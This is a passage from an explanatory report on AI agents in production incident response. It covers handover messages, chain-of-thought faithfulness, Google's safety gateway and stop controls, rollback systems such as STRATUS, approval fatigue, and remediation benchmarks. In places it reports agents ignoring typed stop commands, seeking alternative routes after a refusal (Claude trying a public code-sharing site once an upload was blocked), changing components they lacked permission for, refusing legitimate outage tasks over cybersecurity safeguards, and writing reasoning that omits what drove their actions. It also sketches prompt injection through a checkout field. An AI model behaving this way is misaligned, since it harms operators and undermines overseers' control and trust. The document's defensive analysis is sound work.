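A handover brief has to cover any repairs the agent attempted as well as its investigation. Aires says that his team's agents rank their hypotheses and give a confidence level, evidence and next actions, which is a good format for a read-only agent. An agent that has attempted repairs should also list each change and state whether it is still in place and whether the agent has stopped. The biggest danger is that the agent bases the brief on its own misunderstanding of the outage. In the expired-credential outage, "removed two groups that had logged slightly more errors than the others"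 would let the engineer see how weak the reason was, whereas "removed two faulty groups" would be misleading.

### Rewriting a vague message

Return to the shop's first outage, and suppose that the nine o'clock release reached only nine of its ten groups of servers. The agent is at L3, so it can roll back without approval. At 9:41 it posts this in the incident channel:

> Found an issue with the recent deployment. Working on a fix and will keep everyone posted.

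Responders can't tell which deployment it means, or whether "working on a fix" means reading code or changing production. A more useful message would be:

> **The response agent will restore checkout version 41 at 9:44 unless someone presses Hold.**<br>
> Likely cause (unconfirmed): version 42, released at 9:00.<br>
> Evidence for: since 9:20, 11% of payments have failed on the nine groups running version 42, and none on the group still running version 41 (linked query).<br>
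> Evidence against: failures began at 9:08, eight minutes after the release.<br>
> Expected result: failures below 1% by 9:52. If the 9:52 check finds them still above 1%, the agent will page the database team and make no more changes without approval.<br>
> Pressing Hold after 9:44 stops the rollback partway and leaves any restored groups on version 41.

The evidence compares the two versions over the same period. This is much stronger than noting that errors rose after a release, because a fault at the card processor would probably have affected all ten groups. The expected result lets anyone judge the repair at 9:52 by looking at one graph, even if they know nothing about the agent. The eight-minute gap allows three minutes for the rollback and five for old errors to leave the measuring window. The last line describes what stopping would do. This is one of the three design requirements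 Yan drew from the coding-agent episodes; the others are to show where a permission applies and which state a recovery restores.

D'Antonio and Xie's agent already used a similar template, with fields for the steps taken, the cause, a confidence level, supporting evidence, recommended actions and a way to verify the repair. The agent only gave advice, so it didn't need a start time or a stop button. A template can't guarantee good content, because a language model will fill in a confidence level even without grounds for one.

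The new message is much longer, and responders may have little attention to spare early in an outage, but most of them need only the first line. The whole message is about 100 words and takes half a minute to read, so ten people reading all of it would spend five minutes in total. If eight of them stop after the first line, at four seconds each, and two read to the end, the total is about a minute and a half. The vague message takes attention too, because somebody will have to ask what it means and everyone will see the question and the answer.

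The objection is more convincing against routine progress reports. An agent could post to the whole channel only before it changes production, when a repair fails, or when it abandons its main hypothesis. It could put its other updates on a page for those who want them.

### AI Operator's screen and handover

Google's AI Operator gives the engineer supervising it more detail, according to Google's white paper. No outside researcher appears to have studied how engineers use the system.

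The agent's screen shows its chain of thought, the text that a language model writes as it works through a problem. The screen divides this text into steps, and engineers can comment on each one. At the shop, an engineer who saw the agent comparing server groups could comment that the card processor's credential was due to expire that day. The agent could check this next, and the engineer wouldn't have to take over the investigation. Woods and Sarter wanted this kind of partial control. The white paper doesn't specify how soon a comment takes effect or whether it reaches sub-agents already at work.

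Google requires its agents to record the signals they used, the options they considered, their reasons for choosing an action and their confidence. It keeps the trace of every run of AI Operator, an agent that has handled thousands of incidents. The white paper includes a run in which the agent misdiagnosed the cause and failed to end the incident. A second model then critiqued the agent's logic and filed a bug report with a plan for improving it. The critique helps with later incidents, but it came too late to help the engineer on call.

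Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that the agent "synthesizes" the investigation history it posts when it escalates, which suggests that the history is shorter than the raw trace. A long history would have the same weakness as a log, particularly for an engineer who first needs to know which changes are still in place.

Google says every decision is "fully auditable" because the system displays the agent's reasoning and records each executed change. The claim is convincing for the agent's actions, since the safety gateway is ordinary software that keeps its own record of them. The agent's reasons are less certain, because the only account of them is text the model wrote.

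### Does the written reasoning show why the agent acted?

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence and found that models' written reasoning frequently leaves out what determined their answers. In one experiment, researchers added a hint to the question that gave an answer. The models usually adopted that answer and wrote a justification for it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using a memorised shortcut for numbers of about that size, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying digits.

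These models are old by late 2026, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that tests with hints can exaggerate the problem. But incident channels are full of hints, such as responders' guesses about the cause. An agent that adopts such a guess, as the single agent did in Volvo's early trials, may display reasoning that never mentions the responder.

The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports everyday cases in which the reasoning left out important parts of a model's decision, so a reader could not have predicted the action from it. The paper's method is to change something in the question and see whether the answer changes. A team could do this after an outage by replaying the investigation several times with and without the responder's remark. If the diagnosis changed consistently, the remark affected it, regardless of the stated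 reasoning.

Even when the reasoning does affect the answer, readers may not be able to tell which steps matter. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured each step's effect by having models restart maths problems from that step 50 times and counting how often they reached the original answer. In one solution, two steps looked almost the same because both considered whether there had been an error. The first made no difference, but the second raised the chance of reaching the original answer from about 52% to 94%. When other language models were asked to pick out the important steps, they did better than a simple baseline but far worse than the best score the measurements allowed. An engineer choosing which of AI Operator's steps to comment on may have the same difficulty.

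The study tested small models on maths problems, so its results may not apply to agents handling outages. It is mildly encouraging, though, that solutions to harder problems more often contained at least one step that affected the answer, while on easy problems the model's answer was often fixed before it wrote anything. If agents behave similarly, responders should learn more from their reasoning during a difficult outage than during a routine restart.

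Responders may find the written reasoning of newer models less useful. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented models' poor control over their written reasoning as reassuring, because it makes the text harder to manipulate. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* predicted that models would become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. Better training lets them work out more without writing it down, and some later training can increase their control over what they write. *astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's system card for its Astra model, which reports that the model's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. This research is mainly about catching misbehaviour,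 while responders mostly face honest mistakes, but in both cases the reasoning helps only if it includes what drove the action.

A company that builds its agent on someone else's model may not have the original text of the model's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) records that in May OpenAI supplied summaries of its models' reasoning, and that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models omitted theirs by default. The "live reasoning" on such a company's screen could therefore be a model-written summary of already incomplete reasoning.

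Barez and colleagues still recommend using written reasoning for communication and monitoring, provided that people verify it before relying on it as an explanation. This seems right for outages, because an engineer who reads that the agent is about to investigate the wrong service can redirect it, even if the text omits why the agent chose that service. Before letting the agent change production, the engineer should check the linked data and the dry run rather than rely on the written reasoning.

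### Evidence on the ticket at Kiro

The team that runs Kiro's servers uses a triage agent, which itself runs on Kiro, to give the on-call engineer a finished case to check, according to Somarouthu, a developer on the team. This is also an operator's own account, and Amazon sells Kiro.

At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm reported that responses from an AI model were stalling partway through. Thirteen and a half minutes later, the ticket contained a diagnosis. The agent had narrowed the cause to a bug in production or a problem with adding capacity, confirmed that customers were affected, and recommended a next step. The engineer only had to write a sentence telling the agent to escalate the problem or fix the bug.

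Each claim on the ticket links to the query that produced it. Since 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data, an engineer can repeat most of its work without risk and doesn't have to rely on its account of its reasoning. The agent also left two explanations open, which is better than choosing one to make the message tidier.

Thirteen minutes is a long wait if engineers are already awake and customers can't pay. D'Antonio and Xie's agent posted its first comment in a median of 36 seconds, though presumably after much less investigation. An agent could post the basic facts within a minute and the diagnosis when it is ready.

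The Kiro team runs a separate agent session for each ticket, and a single fault can set off many alarms. Ten agents might then each ask the same upstream team for help. To prevent this, the agents share an escalation tracker that accepts a new record only if none exists for the incident. The first agent creates the record and files the request, and the other nine find the record. The tracker checks and writes in a single operation, which avoids the kind of gap between checking and acting that let AWS's Enactor apply an old plan. The tracker works only if the agents recognise that their tickets belong to the same incident. The single request also has to be right, because the upstream team no longer receives nine others that might contradict it.

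The team learned some of its rules from mistakes. Early agents posted all their work in threads that customers could see, which people found noisy even though the content was accurate. The agent now puts one short post in the thread and the details in a separate work log. According to Somarouthu, partner teams judged the agent by its worst comment, and confident half-answers did more harm than wrong ones. The agent therefore has to test competing explanations before it states a conclusion, and software checks its arithmetic, the state of the alarm and whether the ticket is a duplicate.

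These measures don't protect against bad source material. One outdated line in a reference document caused errors in several tickets before a person noticed, and linking to that document would only have made the errors look better supported. Somarouthu reports hundreds of corrections over thousands of completed runs, but the error rate can't be calculated from these figures, because engineers may have missed some mistakes and some corrections addressed the agent's etiquette rather than factual errors.

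One of those corrections was that the agent must never resolve a ticket or change its severity. Anyone who opens a ticket marked "resolved" therefore knows that a person resolved it.

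## Limits, approvals and stop controls for agents that change production

The Kiro team's agent has a rule never to resolve a ticket, but a language model can misread or ignore a written rule, as some users in Yan's coding-agent episodes discovered. Companies that let agents change production therefore put ordinary software between the agent and the live system. This software can block a change, hold it for a person's approval or stop it partway.

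### One change through Google's safety gateway

Google calls its safety gateway Actus. Suppose Actus protected the online shop during the sale that slowed all ten groups of servers, and an agent at L3 decided that the slowest group was faulty. Going by the description that Papapanagiotou and colleagues give, the request would pass through these steps:

1. The agent picks from a list of repairs that Actus offers, such as moving traffic or adding capacity. It asks to take group 7 out of service.
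2. Actus fills in the missing details and turns the request into an exact plan.
3. It tests the plan in a dry run, which predicts that the other nine groups would rise from 70% to 78% of capacity.
4. It confirms that the change is for an open incident, so an agent can't remove servers on a quiet afternoon because a graph looked odd.
5. It checks for other actions under way that might conflict with this one.
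6. It scores the risk under current conditions, including releases in progress, other incidents, the time of day and how much more failure the service can afford.
7. If the risk is low, it makes the change and keeps checking whether the change worked. If the risk is high, it lowers the agent to L2 and asks an engineer.

During a sale, this request would probably go to an engineer. On an ordinary day, it might go ahead even if no group was faulty, because the checks cover the change, not the diagnosis. The fourth check is also easy to pass during an outage because there is always an open incident.

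The tool that moves the traffic also checks that the remaining servers have room and caps how much a person or an agent can move. These limits should stop the chain of removals described earlier, though perhaps not the first removal. The white paper doesn't report how many requests Actus has refused, or how many of those refusals were correct.

### Stopping every agent at once

Engineers can also use Actus's "Red Button" controls in a severe outage. One control pauses every agent action in progress, another blocks new actions, and a third withdraws L3 from all agents at once.

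Pausing all agents makes sense when several are changing production and nobody knows which change is doing the damage. But it also stops agents that are helping, such as one moving traffic away from a failed data centre. Withdrawing L3 is milder, because agents can still investigate and propose repairs. But every repair then needs approval, and the requests arrive while engineers are busiest. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures it examines.

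These controls should be more reliable than typing "stop" to an agent, which failed in several of Yan's episodes, because Actus blocks the change even if the model doesn't follow instructions. If Actus breaks down, its agents should lose their only way to change production, which is the safer way to fail. However, an agent with another route into production would keep making changes, so the button works only if permissions block other routes.

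### Identities, permissions and rate limits

Google gives its agents their own identities and grants them access to production only when they need it. It also requires rate limits and "circuit breakers", which automatically cut an agent off if it gets stuck in a loop or uses too many resources.

| Control | Harm it blocks | Harm it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | The agent uses everything its engineer has access to | Misuse of the agent's own access |
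| Narrow, temporary permissions | An agent sent to undo a release deletes a database | It undoes the wrong release |
| Rate limit | The agent removes ten groups of servers in a minute | It removes the first one or two |
| Circuit breaker | The agent restarts a service over and over | A single destructive command |

Employees said that Kiro had its operator's permissions before the December outage at AWS, so the first two controls might have prevented it. A rate limit would have been little help, because a single deletion caused the outage.

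Permissions also matter because an attacker may try to trick the agent. They could type instructions into a field on the shop's checkout page, knowing that the text will end up in an error log the agent reads. Podala Narasimha (2026) argues in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* that every safeguard should therefore still work if an attacker has taken full control of the agent. The paper offers a design without measurements, but its requirement is a good test for any list of limits.

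In AWS's example pipeline, software checks only some of the limits on the agent, Kiro, which writes a fix for a person to review. Each fix may change at most three files, with no new files or deletions, and Kiro is told to change nothing if the request is ambiguous. Software checks the number of files and whether Kiro touched any protected ones, but the rules against deletions and guessing appear only in a file of instructions that Kiro reads. The pipeline also lets Kiro run shell commands without asking, so what Kiro can do before the review depends largely on the permissions of the machine it runs on.

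### STRATUS and the rule that a repair must not make things worse

Limits like these don't show whether a permitted repair will work. Another approach is to let the agent try, measure the result and undo the repair if it did harm. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *STRATUS*, a research system that does this. Two of its agents can only read data, a third makes repairs and a fourth undoes them.

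The system first needs a number for how bad the outage is:

*severity* = *a* × alerts + *b* × broken service commitments + *c* × unhealthy machines

The weights *a*, *b* and *c* are positive, and a complete outage has infinite severity. Before a repair, STRATUS records the current state. It then runs up to 20 commands and measures severity again. If severity is the same or lower, the repair stands. Otherwise the undo agent restores the earlier state. Chen and colleagues call this rule Transactional No-Regression and illustrate it with examples like these:

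| Repair | Severity before, during and after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Move work off a faulty machine | 12 → 18 → 9 | Stands |
| Shut a service down, patch it, start it again | 15 → 22 → 11 | Stands |
| The same, but with a faulty patch | 15 → 24 → 30 | Undone, back to 15 |

A repair that isn't undone can't have raised the severity, and undoing a repair restores the earlier severity. So no matter how many repairs the agent tries, the system is never worse after one than when the agent started. This guarantee requires that undo works perfectly and that only one agent changes the system at a time. It also covers only the state after each repair, so customers still experience the severity of 18 during the repair.

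STRATUS keeps a stack of the changes it has made, with the state before each one, and undoes a repair by reversing the newest change first. If the agent had patched a service twice and undid the older patch first, restoring the state before the second patch would then bring the first patch back. STRATUS refuses commands it can't reverse, such as deleting a whole namespace (a named set of resources), and replaces some others. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

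Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two sets of simulated cloud faults. With GPT-4o, it repaired 9 of the 13 faults in AIOpsLab, while the best rival repaired 6. It repaired 2 when limited to one attempt per fault, and 3 when it could retry but not undo its changes. Most of its success therefore came from retrying from a clean state. This took longer, an average of about 13 and a half minutes per fault compared with less than four for the rival.

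In the other set, ITBench, STRATUS repaired 9 of 18 faults whether or not it could undo its changes. Eight of those faults disappeared when the affected programs restarted, but Chen and colleagues say restarting may not fix real faults. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a better one would presumably need fewer attempts. Undo might then add less to the success rate, but it would still limit the damage when the model was wrong.

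### What "no worse" leaves out

A repair can pass the test and still do serious harm if the severity number doesn't fully reflect that harm. Suppose the weights are all 1 and the shop has three minor alerts. The agent's repair clears all three but makes checkout refuse every card, which raises one new alert. Severity falls from 3 to 1, so the repair stays in place. Lost records and missing security patches may not raise an alert at all.

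Severity can also change for reasons unrelated to the repair. If the original fault spreads while the agent is working, severity rises and STRATUS undoes a repair that may have been helping.

In a real outage, the agent is also rarely the only one changing the system. STRATUS's lock stops its own agents from interfering with one another, but it doesn't stop a responder from typing commands, and an undo could erase that responder's fix. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists as an open problem how to undo one agent's work while others are active.

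*Task-State Governance* (2026) distinguishes actions that can't be undone from those that a second action can offset. An agent that wrongly emails every customer about an outage can send a correction, but it may be unable to reverse the deletion of an archive or a completed payment to a supplier. The paper's design marks such steps as permanent in its undo window so that nobody relies on being able to undo them. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) treats changes to a database's structure, broad policy changes and permanent configuration edits as high-risk, because they may have slow side effects or break assumptions that other software relies on.

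Nobody can fully undo a restart, because it erases what the program held in memory. Even a perfect undo restores only the system, and does not complete payments that failed during a bad repair.

A sensible response is to let agents act alone only where their actions can be undone. In *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for security teams, the agent can cut off a suspicious login session by itself, but a person must approve wiping data or destroying a credential. For each action, the agent must also supply a script that an analyst can run with one click to reverse it. However, *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some form of rollback in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed, and fewer still could undo effects outside the agent's own system.

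### Successors to STRATUS

Several systems from 2026 try to catch a bad repair before it reaches production. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, simulate each proposed repair on a simplified copy of the service. Their system, GuardedAct, estimates how much of the service the repair would degrade (its "blast radius") and combines this with a score for how easily people can reverse that type of action:

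*confidence* = 1 − (*blast radius* / *largest blast radius among the proposals*) × (1 − *reversibility*)

Undoing a configuration change has a reversibility score of 0.9, while a restart has a score of 0.1. Actions with a confidence of at least 0.6 run automatically, and the rest go to a person.

In 500 trials with five kinds of fault, GuardedAct degraded 5.2% of the services that had been healthy, compared with 25.6% when a model acted directly. The share of trials that recovered rose from 64% to 87.4%, and GuardedAct sent 35% of actions to a person. Recovery took only 61 seconds on average, so the trials probably didn't include a realistic wait for a person to read each request.

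The formula has two odd consequences. Undoing a configuration change always scores at least 0.9, so it never goes to a person at the standard setting, however much of the service it might disrupt. The score also depends on what else the model proposes. A restart with a blast radius of 4 scores 0.1 and goes to a person if it is the only proposal. If the model also proposes something with a blast radius of 10, the same restart scores 0.64 and runs automatically, which could reasonably surprise an engineer. Comparing each action with a fixed limit would be safer.

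The results are also hard to reconcile. Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.3 leaves only about 5% of actions for human review and raises recovery to 94%. Removing the check should then make little difference, but Cai and colleagues report that it cuts recovery by 14 to 20 percentage points. The reduction in damage is plausible, but the exact numbers need confirmation.

*ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) relies more on small, fixed actions. It lets a model add one copy of a service, slightly increase its processing power, move one copy to another machine or undo a recent release. Ordinary software checks each proposal. The checks refused one of 78 recorded proposals, which asked for three extra copies at once. They also refused every deliberately malicious proposal. The system can automatically undo only the first two actions, and it monitors only whether the copies report that they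 are ready, so it could miss a service that is ready but slow. The test software approved every plan that passed the checks, so the experiments don't show whether people would have approved the right ones.

*POLAR* (2026) criticises STRATUS because people can inspect its undo steps only after the agent has acted. POLAR works out the undo steps beforehand. In *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026), the agent checks after each step whether it has just caused an incident. If so, it contains the damage, repairs it and writes a rule against doing the same thing again. Detection and repair both succeeded more than 90% of the time in tests with three kinds of agent, though none of these was built for outages.

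### What an approver can judge in a minute

Suppose Actus asks an engineer at two in the morning whether the agent may take group 7 out of service. In a minute, the engineer can read which servers the change affects, what the dry run predicts and whether the change can be undone. Finding out whether group 7 is really faulty takes longer, because the engineer has to compare it with the other nine groups. Actus has already done most of the easy checks, which leaves the engineer with the hard one. Bainbridge described much the same irony in industrial plants.

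The request may also leave out the information that matters most for judging it. A third request to remove one group of servers can look exactly like the first, although the first two removals have made it far more dangerous. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information needed to judge an agent's action may not be in the action itself. A good request would therefore state that two groups are already out of service.

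Many approval requests don't show what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For instance, a user who approves a command that runs a script also approves whatever is inside the script. In 80 cases, the user had switched approvals off.

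People switch approval prompts off, or agree without reading them, because there are so many, a problem Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the company also tested whether people would refuse a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

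An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only 6 that it had allowed, so adding their reviews to the classifier would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to just 89.6%. Anthropic was promoting the classifier. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, so engineers guarding a live service would probably do better. Even so, the testers' 13.6% block rate is very low for commands chosen to be obviously dangerous. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

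In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what they had asked for. People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of these seven. Some of the seven were fairly innocent, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed. Excluding that call, the approval rate was 32%, and the approved actions still included permanently deleting a file and reading private messages.

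Another group set standing rules in advance, which should have reduced the number of decisions, but they chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. Writing rules didn't make them stricter. They approved 67% of the unwanted actions they were asked about, perhaps because they assumed that their rules had already filtered out the worst ones.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners similarly said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when short of time. None of these studies observed engineers approving repairs during an outage. Those engineers may see fewer requests and take each more seriously, but they also have less time.

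The obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends only the rest to a person. Asking about a whole plan instead of each command may also help. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual requests. Some users surely reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they spotted a danger, but people at least seem to read the plans.

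### When a safeguard causes the surprise

A safeguard can itself cause an automation surprise because it changes what the agent does. In the earlier example, a gateway lowers an agent to L2 while a responder thinks the repair is running. To prevent this, the incident channel should show the change, and Actus should page somebody else if nobody answers the approval request within a few minutes.

Claude Code has similar transitions. Its automatic mode resumes asking for approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, so an engineer who leaves it working overnight could return to find it waiting for an answer. Automatic mode also suspends any user rule broad enough to let any code run, until the user switches modes. This is sensible for security, but a user who remembers writing the rule might not expect it.

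According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are designed to look for another way when an action is refused, so a refusal may not end the attempt. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but a classifier stopped it. A responder who rejects a restart should therefore check what the agent tries next.

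Stopping a change partway can be worse than letting it finish. In the second STRATUS example, the agent reduces the service to zero running copies, patches it and starts three new copies. If somebody presses stop after the first command, the service stays off. Pausing a traffic move might leave half the customers on each of two incompatible versions. A stop button should therefore let the operator freeze, finish or undo the change, and show what state each option would leave the service in. Designers also need to set the safest default for each type of change in advance, for when the operator has no time to choose.

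AIR's rule would cause a different surprise in an outage. The agent ends its original task after repairing the damage it caused. If that task was to restore payments, payments would still be failing and nobody would be working on them unless the agent also paged someone.

### When acting without approval costs less

Waiting for approval is worthwhile if

*chance the repair is wrong* × *chance the approver notices* × *harm from a wrong repair* > *harm during the wait*

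Suppose ten payments a minute are failing at the shop, and it takes eight minutes to wake an engineer and get an answer, so 80 payments fail during the wait. Suppose also that 5% of the agent's repairs are wrong, and that a wrong repair makes 300 payments fail if undo works and 5,000 if it doesn't. These numbers are invented, but the first two undo rates below come from Cai and colleagues' trials, where 90% of rollbacks succeeded with GuardedAct and 55% when a model acted directly.

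| How often undo works | Average harm from a wrong repair | Payments a perfect approver saves per request | Is the wait worth 80 payments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 770 | 39 | No |
| 55% | 2,415 | 121 | Only if the approver catches two thirds of wrong repairs |
| Never | 5,000 | 250 | Only if the approver catches a third |

With a reliable undo, the agent should act at once, because waiting for approval would lose more payments than even a perfect approver would save. If an engineer is already awake and answers in one minute, the wait loses only ten payments. Approval is then worth having in the first row too, if the engineer catches about a quarter of the wrong repairs. The same repair could therefore run automatically at night and need approval during the day.

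Approval given out of habit adds delay but little protection. An approver who caught only 13.6% of wrong repairs, like Anthropic's testers, wouldn't justify an eight-minute wait in any row of the table.

The case for letting the agent act alone also depends on the worst outcome being limited. If a wrong repair could delete the shop's only copy of its orders, 5,000 payments would be far too low an estimate, and nobody could confidently give the right one. The simplest safeguard is to deny the agent permission to delete that copy.

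## What tests and field measurements show

Before a company lets an agent act without approval, it needs to know how often the agent's repairs are wrong, how often engineers catch the wrong ones, and how much harm the missed ones do. Companies rarely publish these figures. Most published results are about time saved, or about agents working alone on simulated outages.

### Google's time savings

The best field evidence of a benefit comes from a Google tool that gives engineers a single hypothesis about an outage's cause. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report an A/B test in which the mean time to mitigate was 10% lower for incidents handled with the tool than for those handled without it. If the tool was assigned at random, the hypotheses probably caused the difference.

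The white paper doesn't give the number of incidents, the average time in either group or a margin of error. It also doesn't specify whether Google assigned the tool by incident, engineer or team. If Google assigned the tool by team, differences between the teams could explain part of the result.

Google also reports a reduction of roughly 44% "for supported incidents" from its Investigation Dashboards, which gather the relevant graphs, past incidents and playbook advice on one page. Product teams have written more than a hundred automated checks for them. The white paper doesn't define a supported incident or describe the comparison. If the dashboards mainly cover familiar faults, engineers might have fixed those faster anyway. The overall benefit depends on how many incidents qualify. If a quarter of incidents qualified and had previously taken as long as the rest, the average across all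 incidents would fall by 11%.

Both tools help an engineer investigate, so neither result shows what happens when an agent changes production by itself. The results don't measure surprise or harm either. If a wrong hypothesis delays one team by 20 minutes and a right one saves another team 20 minutes, the average time doesn't change. Google doesn't report how often the hypotheses were wrong, or how long incidents lasted when they were.

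### From an injected fault to a score

Researchers can measure wrong repairs more easily on a test system, because they know what they broke. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, published 90 problems of this kind in May. Cognition and Datadog have both used the benchmark in releasing their products. One problem works like this:

1. The benchmark sets up a small social network and sends it simulated user traffic.
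2. It gives the service that handles users a wrong network port, so requests to that service fail.
3. In some runs it also adds noise, such as restarting unrelated programs, so that some symptoms have nothing to do with the fault.
4. The agent gets 30 minutes, with access to measurements, logs, traces and a command line.
5. The agent submits a written diagnosis. A language model marks it with nine yes-or-no questions about where the fault is, what it is and how far it extends. The pass mark is seven, so a diagnosis that misses one of these topics entirely will fail.
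6. The agent repairs the system and submits again. Software checks that the fault is gone and the system is healthy.

Across all 90 problems, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 got both the diagnosis and the repair right in 60.7% of runs without noise and 53.7% with it. Noise made every agent worse at diagnosis, because the agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the fault.

STRATUS, the research system that undoes harmful repairs, fixed 78.5% of the problems with the same model and no noise, but it both fixed and correctly diagnosed only 54.8%. About 30% of its successful repairs therefore followed a wrong diagnosis. Sometimes the agent corrected itself while making the repair. In other cases it matched a symptom to a familiar fix without understanding the cause. The wrong diagnosis wouldn't matter to customers once the service recovered, but an engineer who read it then would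 have good reason to believe it and might rely on it in the next outage.

### Current scores

Older benchmarks are easier to pass. AIOpsLab counts a repair as successful if every service is running afterwards, and ITBench does if the alert clears. In 2025, agents resolved only 11.4% of the reliability scenarios in *ITBench*. By May 2026, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 repaired 83% of the problems that SREGym had taken from these two benchmarks, but only 59% of SREGym's problems with new kinds of failure. In one of the new problems, a disk intermittently failed to return data, and no agent suggested checking it.

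Other benchmarks use recorded data, so the agent can diagnose a fault but not repair it. In OpenRCA, the agent must name the faulty component, the reason and the start time within a 30-minute window, according to *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026). OpenRCA scores only this answer. According to *DataTrace* (2026), OpenRCA 2.0 also checks the reasoning, and many correct answers were found to have no sound evidence behind them.

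Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) penalizes wrong diagnoses more heavily. In one task, customers can't reach a website because a network rule blocks its front end. An agent scores 100% if it names only the rule, 50% if it also names a service that didn't cause the outage, and zero if it misses the rule. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47% in May. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* ranked GPT-5.6 Sol first with 56.2%, ahead of the newer GPT-6 Astra.

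Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 focus more on harm. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) makes an agent run a service while new faults keep arriving. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tests repairs on more realistic applications, including real online-shop software.

| Benchmark | Leading or typical result | Does harm lower the score? |
|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | STRATUS with GPT-4o repaired 9 of 13 faults (2025) | Only if a service is down at the end |
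| ITBench | Agents resolved 11.4% of reliability scenarios (2025) | Not if the alert clears |
| OpenRCA | Strong models solve well under half (2026) | The agent can't act |
| ITBench-AA | GPT-5.6 Sol, 56.2% (November 2026) | The agent can't act |
| SREGym | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, 60.7% (May 2026) | Only if the system is unhealthy at the end |
| SRE-Marathon | Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5, 41.3 out of 100 (September 2026) | A forbidden action halves it |
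| Incident-Arena | GPT-6 Astra, about 65% (October 2026) | Yes, the agent fails the task |

The percentages aren't comparable because the tasks and scoring differ. None of the seven benchmarks includes a human responder. Fu and colleagues cite a human comparison from another benchmark, DBA-Bench, in which database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults and the best automated system repaired 17.9%, but the administrators in that test worked without the agent.

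SRE-Marathon injects about 60 faults in an hour, so roughly six are active at a time. For each fault, an agent earns a third of the credit for grouping the alerts correctly, a third for locating the fault and a third for repairing it. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults before they ended.

Tian and colleagues also counted failed or slow customer requests and compared the total with a run with no intervention. In 7 of the 19 set-ups, the automation left customers worse off. One system that located faults unusually well increased the number of degraded requests by half, but its score didn't suffer because it attempted no forbidden actions. The test used fairly cheap models and far more faults per hour than normal, and each result averages runs on just three applications, so the exact figures may not mean much. The comparison with doing nothing is still the most useful idea in these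 benchmarks.

Incident-Arena checks each repair more thoroughly. After the agent finishes, the benchmark sends fresh traffic for three minutes. It also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, and checks that protected data is intact and that the agent changed only what it was allowed to. GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54% and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 44%, averaged over all reasoning settings.

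In 448 of the 1,948 failed runs, the agent changed something it did not have permission to change, usually in a different part of the system from the fault. Responders would probably not expect such changes. Agents also had trouble leaving a working repair alone. When an agent had made every change in the reference solution, 70% of runs passed if it then stopped, and 53% passed if it kept making changes. Harder tasks may explain some of this gap.

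Fu and colleagues occasionally ran into another kind of surprise, in which a model refused the task because of its cybersecurity safeguards. Retrying usually worked. In a real outage, such a refusal would mean the agent had failed to do something responders were counting on.

Hardly any of these benchmarks include cases where the right response is to change nothing. Real alerts are often false alarms, so an agent that always finds something to repair could score well and still make unnecessary changes when on call.

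### Google's nightly evaluation

Google tests its agents every night on recent incidents from its own services. This avoids unrealistic test systems, but Google has to know the right answer for each incident. It sorts these answers into three grades. Human experts verify the Gold answers, software calibrated against the Gold answers produces the Silver ones, and other software-generated answers are Bronze.

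Labeling errors can make an agent look less accurate than it is. If the automatic labels are wrong in 10% of incidents, an agent that is right in 95% of incidents will match the label in only about 86% (0.95 × 0.9). Google therefore has people review a varied sample of incidents before it decides whether an agent is accurate enough to act.

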